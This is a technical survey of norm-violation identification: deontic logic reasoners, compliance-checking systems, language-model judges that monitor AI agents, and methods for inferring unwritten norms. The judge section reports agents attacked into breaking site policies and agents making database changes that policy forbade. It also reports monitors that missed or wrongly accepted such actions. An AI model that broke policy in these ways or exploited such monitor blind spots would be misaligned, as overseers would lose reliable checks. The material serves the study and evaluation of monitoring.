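**A contrary-to-duty norm applies when another norm is broken.** N3 takes effect when the seller misses the deadline in N1, but the seller has still broken N1. It is easy to mistake such a norm for an exception because "Ship within 48 hours; otherwise, refund the fee" sounds much like "Ship within 48 hours unless you refund the fee". Under the "unless" wording, however, a seller who ships late and refunds the fee has complied.

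It is also a mistake to treat N1 as overridden by N3. Van der Torre argues that a violated obligation remains in force, although it no longer guides the agent's actions. He criticises solutions to contrary-to-duty puzzles that restore consistency by deleting the violated obligation, comparing them to treating symptoms instead of the disease. Deleting N1 would also remove the reason for the refund.

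To distinguish the patterns, the designer can ask whether the seller could have satisfied every norm that applied to it:

| Pattern | Could the seller have satisfied every applicable norm? | What the monitor should report |
|---|---|---|
| exception | yes, and it did | no violation |
| unresolved conflict | no | the norm the seller broke, and the conflict |
| contrary-to-duty norm | yes, by shipping on time | N1, and also N3 if the refund is overdue |

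### Finding which norms don't fit the facts

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and van der Torre introduced in 2000, can represent all three patterns. A norm is a pair (*a*, *x*), meaning that *x* is obligatory given *a*. The pair is neither true nor false. A program takes the facts as input and produces the obligations as output. If the output contradicts the facts, the program can look for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts.

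*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) describes an open-source reasoner for this logic called *rio*. It translates each problem into a series of questions for a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. One of Steen's examples is a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which you ought to help your neighbour. If you help, you ought to tell them you are coming, and if you don't help, you ought not to tell them. Given that you don't help, the largest consistent set contains both conditional norms but not the duty to help, which is the norm you violated. *rio* therefore concludes that you ought not to tell your neighbour you are coming.

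The complaint about order 23 works in a similar way. The norms are:

```
N1: (paid, ¬late)
N2: (always, ¬unverified)
N3: (paid ∧ late, refund)
```

The facts are that the buyer paid and that the parcel was late or went to an unverified address. The largest consistent sets are {N2, N3} and {N1, N3}. The first omits N1 and the second omits N2, which matches DIODE's minimal diagnoses of {V1} and {V2}.

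Each set may lead to different obligations. Some versions of the logic add obligations to the input as if the agent had fulfilled them. With {N2, N3}, the program would treat the address as verified, infer that the parcel was late, and conclude that the seller owes a refund. With {N1, N3}, it would treat the parcel as on time and find no refund due. *rio* has a "credulous" setting, which combines the obligations from all the sets, and a "skeptical" setting, which keeps only those they have in common. Only the credulous setting would require the refund, so a designer who wants proof of lateness before making the seller pay should use the skeptical setting.

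A norm can be omitted without having been violated. At hour 47, the seller hasn't broken any norm on order 24, but N1 and N2 require incompatible actions, so each largest set must omit one of them. A monitor that treated every omitted norm as violated would report a breach too early.

Steen applies *rio* to a real legal conflict. In 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union about the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The German court thought the EU court had made a methodological error by leaving out a step of its assessment. Steen's encoding has nine norms, including one under which the omission was an error and another under which the ruling was sound. The program finds three largest consistent sets. One fits the EU court's view, and the other two fit the German court's. Logic alone can't determine which court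 was right, but *rio* lets the user rank the norms and keep only the preferred sets.

In the worst case, the program has to check every subset of the norms, which is over a million subsets for 20 norms. Steen prints a simple search procedure, mainly as an illustration, and suggests faster techniques that have the same worst case. The printed procedure can also return sets that aren't the largest. For order 23, it would return {N1} as well as {N1, N3}, and a monitor that read violations from the omitted norms would wrongly flag a possible breach of N3. Discarding every set that is contained in another fixes this.

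### Naming an act that never happened

Standard input/output logic treats whole statements as units, so "the seller ships order 17" and "the seller ships order 18" have nothing in common. Robaldo and Sun combine it with a logic by Jerry Hobbs, which extends Davidson's approach by giving names to states as well as events. They call both "eventualities". The combination is reified input/output logic. If we leave out the deadline, N1 looks roughly like this for each seller *s* and order *o*:

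```
( Rexist(e1) ∧ payment'(e1, o) ∧ sellerOf(s, o),
  Rexist(e2) ∧ ship'(e2, s, o) )
```

The predicate *Rexist* means that an eventuality really exists. The norm therefore requires that if there is a payment *e1* for the order, there is also a shipment *e2* of that order by its seller.

An eventuality can have a name without really existing. Robaldo and Adebayo (2021), in *Compliance checking in reified I/O logic via SHACL*, give the example of someone who wants to fly, where the wanting exists but the flying doesn't. This helps with omissions, because a monitor can refer to the shipment the seller should have made by hour 48.

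However, *e2* names the shipment, not the norm, so it doesn't identify which norm the seller broke. Robaldo and Adebayo also name obligations, so that one norm can refer to another. In their example, a manager is obliged to attend a meeting, and a secretary is obliged to write this obligation in the manager's diary. The name refers to the manager's duty at a certain time, so it is closer to a norm instance than to a norm identifier. A designer would still have to link the name to the rule behind the duty.

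Robaldo and Adebayo translate the logic into SHACL, a W3C standard for checking RDF data. RDF stores facts as triples of subject, predicate and object. They turn obligations into SHACL "shapes", conditions that the data must meet, and definitions into SHACL rules, which add new triples.

The translation is tested on a small example with three 13-year-olds whose personal data companies are processing. Consent normally makes the processing lawful, except that children below their country's minimum age need a parent's consent. The minimum ages in the example are 16 in Germany, 13 in Spain and 14 in Italy.

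| Child | Country | Who consented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans | Germany | parent | lawful |
| Pedro | Spain | child | lawful |
| Luca | Italy | child | unlawful |

The rules check the child's age before they check consent, so the exception can block the general rule. The shape *CheckLawfulness* then detects that the processing of Luca's data is unlawful. A SHACL report can include the name of the shape, which works as a norm identifier if each norm has its own shape. But the name *CheckLawfulness* shows only that the processing was unlawful, not that Luca's age was the reason.

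### A comparison of reasoners

*Taking stock of available technologies for compliance checking on first-order knowledge* (Robaldo, Batsakis and colleagues, 2022) compares several reasoning systems by encoding the product licence in each. In the later journal version, the licence has eight norms: three prohibitions, three permissions and two obligations. Four of them override other norms. There is also one compensatory norm, requiring a company that publishes results without approval to remove them. Robaldo and colleagues left out all deadlines, including the original 24-hour limit for removal.

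The systems work in different ways:

- SHACL applies its rules directly to RDF data.
- Clingo and DLV2 are solvers for answer set programming (ASP), in which a program searches for sets of facts that satisfy all the rules at once. DLV is a related system.
- PROLEG is a Prolog library for legal rules.
- Arg2P constructs arguments for and against each conclusion.
- SPINdle uses defeasible logic and needs a separate copy of each rule for every individual.

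They ran the systems on artificial data describing 10, 30 and 50 states of affairs, using an ordinary PC. The running times in seconds were:

| System | 10 | 30 | 50 | Explains its conclusions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASP (clingo) | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.051 | no |
| ASP (DLV2) | 0.055 | 0.034 | 0.055 | no |
| DLV | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.097 | no |
| SHACL | 0.091 | 0.122 | 0.148 | no |
| SPINdle | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.187 | no |
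| PROLEG | 0.398 | 0.631 | 1.374 | yes |
| Arg2P | 398 | 1,040 | 1,927 | yes |

On the largest dataset, which had fifty states of affairs, Arg2P took 32 minutes and clingo took about 0.05 seconds. Arg2P's time grew roughly in proportion to the data, at 35 to 40 seconds per state of affairs, so processing a few thousand marketplace orders would take more than a day. The test was small, but many proposals have been tested less. *Efficient compliance checking of RDF data* notes that most exist only in theory or as sample implementations that nobody has tested on large datasets. Speed also depends on the data format. According to *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024), only a few of the available reasoners can process RDF directly, and translating very large datasets for the others would take too long.

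The systems also differ in how easily a designer can write exceptions. In PROLEG, Arg2P and SPINdle, the designer can declare that one rule is stronger than another. In ASP, as in Akinkunmi and Babalola's notation, the designer has to mention each exception in the general rule. Arg2P needs a separate violation rule for each type of action, such as evaluating or publishing. SPINdle has no built-in way to express compensation, so Robaldo and colleagues had to add rules for it.

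The slow systems' ability to explain their conclusions seems to be an important advantage for identifying norms. An ASP solver returns a set of facts without showing which rules produced them. In the printed ASP encoding, the rule for prohibitions is:

```
violation(viol(X)) :- prohibited(X), rexist(X), not compensated(X).
```

Here *X* is an action, so the result identifies the publication but not the article that prohibited it. Article 2 restricts publishing results, and Article 3 restricts publishing comments about the evaluation. If one publication contained both results and comments, the program could derive *prohibited(X)* from each article but would record only one violation.

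A designer can fix this without an explanation system by adding the article to the conclusion, as Akinkunmi and Babalola do:

```
violation(viol(X, N)) :- prohibited(X, N), rexist(X), not compensated(X, N).
```

The fast solvers can then report which article a company broke. An explanation would still be useful for showing why an exception didn't apply.

The condition *not compensated* causes another problem. If a company publishes without approval and leaves the results online, the program reports two violations, one for publishing and one for not removing the results. If the company removes them, the program reports neither. Robaldo and colleagues acknowledge that the original violation still happened, but their program doesn't record it. In the marketplace, a seller who refunded every late delivery would appear never to have broken N1. The program should record the violation and its compensation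 separately.

The encoding can also miss a company's failure to publish. The rule for Article 4 can make a publication obligatory only if the data already contain an entry for it, whether or not the publication took place, so the program finds no violation if nobody has created that entry. The rules for compensation avoid this problem by creating an entry for the removal that the company owes, and the rule for Article 4 could do the same for the missing publication.

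## Using language models to judge norms written in plain language

The methods described so far all require someone to encode the norms first. A rule like "pack fragile goods carefully" is hard to turn into a query, and most rulebooks contain many such rules. A language model used as a judge instead reads the norm as written and compares it with a description of what the agent did. Using a judge avoids the encoding work, but its output is a prediction, so someone has to measure how often it identifies the right norm.

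### Asking for a verdict on each norm

The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the model the norms, each with its identifier, and any definitions they mention.
2. Give it the events in order, with their times, and the hour at which the log ends.
3. Ask for a separate verdict on each norm ("violated", "not violated" or "cannot be determined") and for the events that support it.

For order 17 at hour 72, a correct judge would answer "violated" on N1 and cite the payment at hour 0 and the shipment at hour 60. It would also answer "violated" on N3, but there is no refund to cite, so the format has to let the judge cite an absence, such as "no refund between hours 48 and 72". If the log covers several orders, the judge should give a verdict for each combination of norm and order.

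Instead of judging each norm separately, a judge can give one verdict on the whole list. Ye and Steinhardt did this in their simulations, where the judge often flagged fewer violations than a more capable one. A prompt in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) combines parts of both approaches. Each item of a policy has an identifier, and the judge is told to return only the identifiers of the violated items. The output is short, but if it doesn't include N3, readers can't tell whether the judge checked N3 or overlooked it.

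Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, measured how much this choice matters. They attacked a web agent so that it broke the policies of sites such as GitLab and Reddit, and human annotators reviewed the list of violated rules for each run. They then prompted GPT-4o to find the violations, either with the whole policy in one prompt or with a separate prompt for each rule. Chen and colleagues' own system, also called ShieldAgent, first translates the rules into logic.

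| Method | Violated rules named | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole policy in one prompt | 31.5% | 7–8% | 6–7 |
| one prompt per rule | 69–75% | 15–18% | 75–80 |
| rules translated into logic | 88–93% | 4–6% | 31–34 |

With one prompt, GPT-4o correctly classified about three quarters of the runs as safe or unsafe, but it named less than a third of the violated rules. Checking each rule with a separate prompt more than doubled that share but took around 30 queries per run. It also doubled the false alarms, probably because each additional check is another chance to make a mistake and a run counted as unsafe if GPT-4o flagged any rule. If each of 27 checks had an independent 0.7% chance of a false alarm, GPT-4o would wrongly flag about 17% of the safe runs.

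### Household stories

*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of separate verdicts. The models are now old, but the paper is still useful because it gives the accuracy for every norm.

A program generated 80 stories about a family of four. Each story had 6 to 30 events, such as "Emily moved the tomato to the white crate". The ten norms included a ban on children entering crawl spaces. Three people judged each story, and their majority answer served as the reference. Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 each received the norms and a story, and had to give a verdict with reasoning for every norm.

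Llama 2 averaged 58% accuracy, Mixtral 81% and GPT-4 86%. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 62.5% on the norm of keeping fruit and vegetables in the refrigerator to 100% on the norm against entering an occupied bathroom. Yet GPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that the humans found, while raising a false alarm in only 4% of the cases where they found none.

Together, these figures imply that the humans found a violation in about a fifth of the 800 judgments. A program that always answered "not violated" would have scored about 80%. GPT-4 scored six points higher than that, Mixtral barely higher, and Llama 2 much lower.

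GPT-4 may have been more cautious than the 51% suggests, because some of the violations it missed may be cases where it answered "cannot be determined". It often gave this answer, which He and colleagues counted as "no" because the human majority never gave it. A working monitor should send any case that gets this answer to a person.

He et al. also report that all three models did better on prohibitions than on obligations. Their averages match their results for individual norms only if the labels are swapped for two norms, the ban on entering a couple's bedroom without knocking and the duty to supervise children in the workshop. With the labels as printed, GPT-4 still does better on prohibitions (91% against 82%), but Llama 2 does better on obligations (63% against 53%). The distinction also depends partly on wording, since "don't enter without knocking" could be written as "knock before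 entering".

### Precision and recall for each norm

Accuracy overstates how well a model detects violations even more when violations are rarer. Suppose a seller handles 1,000 orders and breaks N2 on 20 of them. The counts below are invented.

| | Judge reports a breach of N2 | Judge reports no breach of N2 |
|---|---|---|
| seller broke N2 | 10 | 10 |
| seller complied with N2 | 5 | 975 |

The judge is right about 985 orders, so its accuracy is 98.5%. Always answering "no breach" would give 98%. Two other measures are more informative:

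- **Recall** for a norm is the share of its violations that the judge reports under that norm. Here it is 10 out of 20, or 50%.
- **Precision** for a norm is the share of reports naming it that are correct. Here it is 10 out of 15, or 67%.

Suppose that in four of the five false reports, the seller had broken N1 instead. A test that only checked whether there was a violation would count those four reports as correct. Scoring each norm separately counts each of them as two errors, a false alarm for N2 and a missed violation of N1. Separate scoring is right here because such a report would lead the seller to correct the wrong fault.

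### Stories in text and pictures

Some monitors have images instead of a log. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models on 30 short stories and on comic strips of the same stories. The stories covered five norms, such as not littering and being punctual, in six variants each. In some variants, a character obeys the norm, with or without praise. In others, a character breaks it, and bystanders may ignore, advise or scold the offender. The models answered eight questions about each story, starting with "What is the norm?"

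The models averaged 95% on text and 84% on images. GPT-4o did best on both, with 98.75% on text and 92.5% on images. The models named the norm with over 96% accuracy on text, but on images their accuracy on this question varied more between scenarios than on any other question.

The pictures, which GPT-4o drew, may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. A few strips also fitted a different story, about politeness. But two outside evaluators, who each checked one scenario, agreed with the authors' answers on 96% of the image questions and at least 98% of the text questions, so they did only a few points worse on the pictures.

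The scores are also easier to achieve than they look, because six of the eight questions need only a yes or no, and the stories are designed so that "no" is correct about 70% of the time. Each story centres on one norm, so the models didn't have to choose from a list of similar ones. The hardest variant involved a rule about enforcing rules, in which a character punishes bystanders for failing to punish an offender. Median accuracy on that variant was 75%.

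The scores above are a poor guide to what current models can do, because newer models have appeared since both experiments. For example, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) uses GPT-6 Sol as a judge. More recent tests use longer records and more rules.

### Testing judges on what agents do

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) presents PolicyGuardBench, a set of about 60,000 pairs, each containing one policy and one record of a web agent's actions. The judge decides whether the agent violated that policy. It never has to choose among rules, although a monitor could run it once per rule and collect the names of the violated rules. Wen and colleagues trained a small model for this task, PolicyGuard-4B, which reaches 90% accuracy. Independent human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels in 90% of a sample, so a much higher score would be hard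 to interpret.

About 90% of PolicyGuard-4B's errors are missed violations. If violations make up 42% of the test set, as they do in the benchmark as a whole, the model finds about four fifths of them and wrongly flags about 1.5% of the compliant cases, so about 97% of the violations it reports are real. In a marketplace where only 1% of cases were violations, about two thirds of its reported violations would be wrong at the same error rates.

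*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can choose the right rule. It contains 318 customer-service conversations, each with about 17 turns and three or four violations. At every turn, the judge must name the guideline that applies and decide whether the agent violated it. To create a violation, Yang and colleagues gave the agent an altered version of a guideline, so they knew which guideline it would break. They kept only alterations that another judge failed to notice, which makes these violations harder to spot than typical ones.

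The strongest general model, Gemini 3 Pro, flagged 91–95% of the violating turns, depending on the industry, but this includes turns where it named the wrong guideline. It got every turn right in only 49–57% of conversations. That measure requires the right guideline throughout, so one mistake in 17 turns fails the whole conversation. Neither figure shows how often the judge named the right guideline when there was a violation, which a marketplace would need to know.

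Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, ask where an agent's action came from, for example which policy governed a cancellation or where the agent got the reservation number. With prompting alone, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the right source 60.4% of the time. A system built on three small models reached 64.5%. These figures combine four types of question, so accuracy on policy questions alone could be higher or lower.

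A judge could do well on some tests just by recognising forbidden tools. To prevent this, *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set in which every violation involves a permitted tool, so the judge has to examine how the agent used the tool and in what context. N2 is a norm of this kind, because shipping is allowed and only the address makes a shipment a violation.

Overall verdicts still do badly on recent tests. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares four automatic evaluators with human labels on airline and retail conversations. None of the four judged policy compliance more accurately than always answering "compliant", which was right 69% of the time. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent changed the database when the policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a reservation it should have refused to cancel. A GPT-4.1 mini judge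 accepted all 11, with or without the policy document. The strongest judge accepted six without the policy. With the policy, it rejected all 11 but also most of the correct conversations.

A simple check without a language model also caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one took place. Someone has to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change, but a marketplace could do that for many of its norms.

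Human labels have limits too. Im's two annotators agreed on policy compliance in only 74% of the conversations, even after meeting to settle their criteria, and much of that agreement could have been due to chance. Labels from a benchmark's scoring may not cover all of the rules. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the benchmark checked only whether the agent had carried out the customer's request. It counted as successful some conversations that GPT-6 Sol rejected because the agent had sent a message and used a tool in the same turn, which the policy prohibits. In such cases, the judge may have found a real violation that the reference label leaves out.

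### Why judges name the wrong norm

Overlapping rules are the main cause of error in CompliBench. Yang and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's mistakes by hand and found that choosing the wrong guideline accounted for 57% of them on compliant turns and 70% on violating turns. Behaviour that breaks one guideline can look correct under another, so the judge matches it to the second guideline and finds no violation. For example, a seller's apology for a delay might comply with a rule about keeping buyers informed, and a judge that matches the message to that rule could miss the breach of N1. Stating in each norm how it differs from similar ones may help.

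A judge can also reach the right verdict but cite the wrong rule. In one of the conversations, an agent transfers a caller to a human and then says goodbye politely. GPT-5 correctly found no violation, but it cited the rule about transfers instead of the rule about ending calls. This mistake was harmless, but a report that cited N2 for a late parcel would cost the buyer a refund. A program can check that every event a judge cites is in the log, but checking that the event supports the verdict is much harder.

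Violations by inaction are difficult to identify because a judge has to notice that an action is missing from the record. One household norm requires the person closest to the phone to answer it. In He and colleagues' sample story, the phone rings twice and nobody answers. The whole family starts in the living room with the phone, and seven-year-old Ann is presumably still there because she never appears in the story. To identify her as the offender, a judge has to notice both that nobody answered and that the story never mentions her. GPT-4 scored 70% on this norm.

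When a deadline passes, a program can add a line to the log such as "hour 48: deadline for order 17, no shipment recorded", much as T-Norm treats a deadline as an event. The judge can then cite that line.

Judging violations also requires facts that neither the norm nor the log contains. Another household norm bans fruit and vegetables that contain citric acid, so applying it to beetroot requires knowing whether beetroot does. The models had no floor plan, and Llama 2 sometimes responded as if rooms such as the kitchen had crawl spaces. He et al. had to state in the prompt that nobody else was in the house and that events not mentioned in the story did not occur. The second instruction works like negation as failure, so it is safe only if the log is complete.

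Summarising the log can remove necessary facts. Im also tested safeguards that check an agent's action before it takes effect. In the cases Im traced, the summary given to the safeguard left out the order's status and whether the customer had logged in, so the safeguard rejected valid requests.

### Translating the norms into logic first

Designers can also divide the work. A language model translates the rulebook into logic once, and then extracts the facts of each case. A solver such as clingo applies the rules. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, compared this method with giving a model the whole policy and asking for the answer. The results for one of their four models, GPT-OSS-120B, were:

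| Task | Model with the policy text | Model and solver |
|---|---|---|
| airline baggage fees | 38% | 100% |
| income tax | 7% | 31% |
| basketball salary rules | 25% | 48% |
| workplace conduct | 95% | 96% |

The first two tasks involve calculating an amount. The basketball task is closer to norm monitoring, because the answer has to identify which team broke the salary rules and in which transaction.

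The solver also makes the answers more consistent. When Nair and colleagues reworded the baggage questions, for example by making them longer or more frustrated in tone, accuracy with the solver stayed at 98%, while accuracy without it fell to 27%. A solver always draws the same conclusions from the same facts, so rewording can cause errors only in the step where the model extracts the facts.

But translation can lose part of the rulebook, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations. On the tax task, all four models scored exactly 31% despite large differences in size, which suggests that the translated rules they shared limited the score. Such an error affects every case in the same way, so omitting an exception to N2 would produce a false report for every seller who relied on it.

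The solver also doesn't help with vague terms. For workplace conduct, the model still has to decide whether someone's behaviour was inappropriate, which leaves little for the solver to work out. "Pack fragile goods carefully" would have the same problem, because a solver can apply the rule only after the model has decided what counts as careful.

Handwritten rules have gaps too. The eight rules in *trajectory-judge* (2026) caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. An additional rule about the order of steps caught all 50 cases in which the agent used the wrong tool, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs that the original rules had passed.

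A language model is not a good substitute for a solver in handling the logic. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that smaller models do worse even on simple formulas, and that frontier models also have trouble with complex ones.

Translation can also break the link between a rule and its identifier, as normalising ODRL policies can. Chen and colleagues' system splits compound rules and merges rules that seem redundant, so a designer has to make sure each rule keeps its reference to the original policy. The system also weights rules differently when deciding whether an action is safe. It can therefore find that an agent broke a rule and still classify the action as safe, so a monitor should read the list of violated rules as well as the overall verdict.

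In the marketplace, N1 and N3 depend only on times and records, so database queries can check them. If buyers confirm their addresses in messages, N2 could be checked with a language model and a query together. The model would read the messages and record whether the buyer of order 18 had confirmed the address, and the query would apply the norm. The violation report could then quote the message, so that a seller could challenge the model's reading of it.

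## Inferring the norm when no list of norms is given

Newcomers to an online community often have no rulebook, whereas the seller in the marketplace can read N1, N2 and N3. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Rita, who joins an online auction without knowing that it forbids anyone who has won three items of one type in a row to bid for a fourth. She can watch people bid and see that some of them get into trouble. The monitor chose between norms on a list for order 23, but Rita has to work out what the norms are before she can identify the one somebody broke.

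A newcomer must infer norms from how other people behave and whom they sanction, and sanctions may reveal little. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that people often sanction with silence, avoidance or exclusion, without mentioning a rule. The newcomer must also be able to recognise a sanction. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) conjectures that newcomers will adopt a population's norms, but it assumes that they know which actions are sanctions. The methods below that use sanctions make the same assumption.

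### Working backwards from a sanction

Savarimuthu and colleagues' Prohibition Norm Identification (PNI) algorithm treats a sanction as a signal that the target recently did something wrong. Their setting is a simulated park where agents move around, eat and sometimes litter, and a few agents yell at those who litter. An observer does four things:

1. It stores recent events, such as those of the last 20 time steps.
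2. When one agent sanctions another, it extracts the offender's last few actions. In the experiments, this window contains three actions.
3. It calculates how often each action, and each sequence of actions, appears in these windows. The common ones become candidate norms.
4. It asks another agent whether each candidate really is a norm.

Their worked example has ten windows, each of which ended in a sanction:

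| Candidate | Share of windows |
|---|---|
| eat | 100% |
| litter | 100% |
| eat, then litter | 100% |
| litter, then eat | 50% |
| move | 40% |

With a threshold of 50%, the first four become candidates. The algorithm includes sequences because a community might ban a combination, such as littering twice. (The paper's formula divides by the total number of events instead of the number of windows. That would give eating 14 out of 30, or 47%, and no single action would reach the threshold, so the example must use the share of windows.)

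Eating scores 100% because agents in the park usually eat before they litter, so raising the threshold doesn't rule it out. In an experiment with 100 agents, 46 littered and four punished litterers. One observer found seven candidates at a threshold of 25%, five at 50% and three at 100%: eating, littering, and eating followed by littering. PNI can't separate these three because it counts only windows that end in a sanction. It therefore ignores agents who eat, use the bin and aren't sanctioned, although they are evidence that eating is allowed.

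The observer therefore depends on asking. When agents could ask only the four punishers, every agent in the park had learned the norm by iteration 91. When they could ask anyone who already knew it, this took only seven iterations. The faster method relies on hearsay, so a mistaken answer could spread just as quickly. Savarimuthu and colleagues prefer asking about specific candidate norms to asking for all the norms, because the full list may be long and mostly irrelevant. They acknowledge that the other agent could lie either way. The observer could instead test a candidate norm by littering, but it would risk a sanction.

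PNI also lets agents drop norms. In an experiment with four societies, the last punisher left one society around iteration 463, and the norms against eating and littering had disappeared there by iteration 560. Dropping a norm is reasonable if the community no longer cares about it, but sanctions also stop when everyone complies, so an agent using PNI may forget a norm because everyone follows it.

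A short window can leave out events needed to identify a norm. Rita's auction rule needs a window of at least four events, and a short one would miss the speeding that led to a ticket two days later. Omissions are a worse problem. If the marketplace fined the seller at hour 48 for not shipping order 17, the only earlier events for that order would be the purchase and the payment, so PNI might propose a ban on taking payment. Savarimuthu and colleagues have a separate algorithm for obligations, which looks for events that are missing before a sanction. They suggest running it first to avoid such false prohibitions.

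### Inferring norms from what agents avoid

If everyone in the park uses the bins, nobody yells, so PNI cannot infer the norm. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) proposes a method for this case. It assumes that the observer knows which plans the other agents could follow. The observer infers an agent's goal from its actions, then generates every other plan that would have achieved the same goal. The method treats options that agents never take as possible prohibitions and steps that they always take as possible obligations.

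One of their examples is a rule against travelling via London. An observer would infer this rule if they knew that people can fly from Aberdeen to Paris via London but saw everyone take another route.

However, travellers may avoid London because it costs more. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost can lead the method to infer false prohibitions, and that a step can look obligatory because there is no alternative. In the park, everyone who has a picnic eats, so the method would infer a duty to eat.

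In the basic version, a single traveller who changes planes in London permanently eliminates the prohibition. An extended version tolerates violations by counting the evidence for and against each norm and comparing the ratio with a threshold. But the printed algorithm never counts evidence against an obligation, so something an agent does only once can become an obligation. To fix this, the algorithm should count each time an agent completes the task without that step as evidence against the obligation.

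Neither version can learn a norm like N3, because both require a norm to be triggered by a task, such as travelling, and not by the violation of another norm.

### Weighing both kinds of evidence

Savarimuthu, Oren and Meneguzzi later joined Stephen Cranefield to combine their approaches. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, start with a set of possible norms and update the odds of each one after every observation:

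```
new odds = old odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norms)
```

The same rule can compare two norms. Suppose a newcomer to the park knows that exactly one of "no littering" and "no eating" is a norm, and considers them equally likely. Other agents sanction a breach with probability 0.6 and an innocent act with probability 0.05. The newcomer makes three observations:

| Observation | Probability under "no littering" | Probability under "no eating" | Updated probability of "no littering" |
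|---|---|---|---|
| an agent eats and litters, and someone yells | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| an agent only eats, and nobody yells | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| an agent only litters, and someone yells | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The first observation doesn't distinguish between the norms because both predict it equally well. The second favours "no littering" because 60% of breaches lead to a sanction, so an agent who broke a norm by eating would probably have been sanctioned. PNI would ignore the second observation. It would find littering in both windows that ended in a sanction and eating in one, so a 50% threshold would keep both candidates.

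The final 0.97 depends on there being exactly one norm. Suppose the newcomer also considers "both" and "neither", gives all four possibilities equal priors, and expects a sanction with probability 0.6 whenever an agent breaks at least one norm. After the same observations, "no littering" alone has a probability of 0.68 and "both" has 0.29. Littering is still almost certainly banned, but there is a 31% chance that eating is banned. If three more agents eat and nobody yells at them, that chance falls to about 3%.

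Cranefield and colleagues compare each norm separately with the hypothesis that there are no norms. In the example, the three observations multiply the odds of "no littering" by 144 and those of "no eating" by about 5. A newcomer who started with even odds and accepted every norm that became more likely than "no norms" would accept both, although a direct comparison favours "no littering" by 28 to 1. The odds of "no eating" rise because it explains the first sanction, even though "no littering" already explains it. Considering sets of norms would fix this, but Cranefield and colleagues leave that for future work.

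Their method also updates the odds using the plans that agents choose. Suppose four equally attractive routes lead to a destination, two of them would break a candidate norm, and agents comply 99% of the time. Each traveller who takes a permitted route roughly doubles the norm's odds, and each who takes a forbidden route divides them by 100. It therefore takes about seven compliant travellers to outweigh one violation.

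Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on agents moving through a random network of 35 locations, in a scenario with seven norms. They compared it with Savarimuthu's data mining and with Oren and Meneguzzi's extended algorithm. The results after 20 observations were:

| Probability of violation | Bayesian: precision / recall | Data mining: precision / recall | Plan recognition: precision / recall |
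|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The setup of the comparison favours the Bayesian method, because Cranefield and colleagues generated the observations with the model of behaviour that the method assumes and wrote the norms in its language. They also don't mention letting the data-mining agents ask other agents about candidate norms, a step PNI relies on to remove false ones.

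More importantly, these figures evaluate the agent's plans, not whether it identified the right norms. Precision here is the share of the agent's own plans that complied with the true norms, and recall is the share of compliant plans that the agent was willing to use. The Bayesian agent adopted about 18 norms, so at least 11 were not among the seven in the scenario. An agent can avoid violations by following extra norms, but a violation report based on them would often name a norm that doesn't exist.

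### How well newcomers learn norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, measure which norms the learner identifies. In their simulation, agents harvest apples and clean a river. A newcomer watches three experienced agents follow five norms and must identify them among 68 possibilities without seeing any sanctions. After 300 steps, it had found 83% of the true norms (recall), but only 32% of the norms it believed in were true (precision). On average, it therefore had about four norms right and nine wrong. A quarter of the way through, its recall was 25% and its precision 47%, so further observation helped it find true norms but added more false ones.

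Some of the false norms overlapped with true ones. The learner updated its belief in each norm as if no others existed, which is the same problem that keeps "no eating" plausible in the park example. It also missed a true norm, the farmers' duty to pay the cleaners. Its average confidence in that norm was only 0.4, probably because a farmer had to chase a cleaner around to pay and often failed.

Recent experiments put language models in the newcomer's position. *SCENE* (2026) uses group chats, where the hidden norm might be to respond to bad news with a joke. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated places such as a café and 50 invented norms, including ones about which door to leave by and what shape a queue should have. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red X visible to everyone appears on that agent. The model has 200 steps to learn the norm, then must complete new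 tasks without breaking it.

Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55% of the test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44%, but this rose to 91% when Li and colleagues gave it the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm rather than following it.

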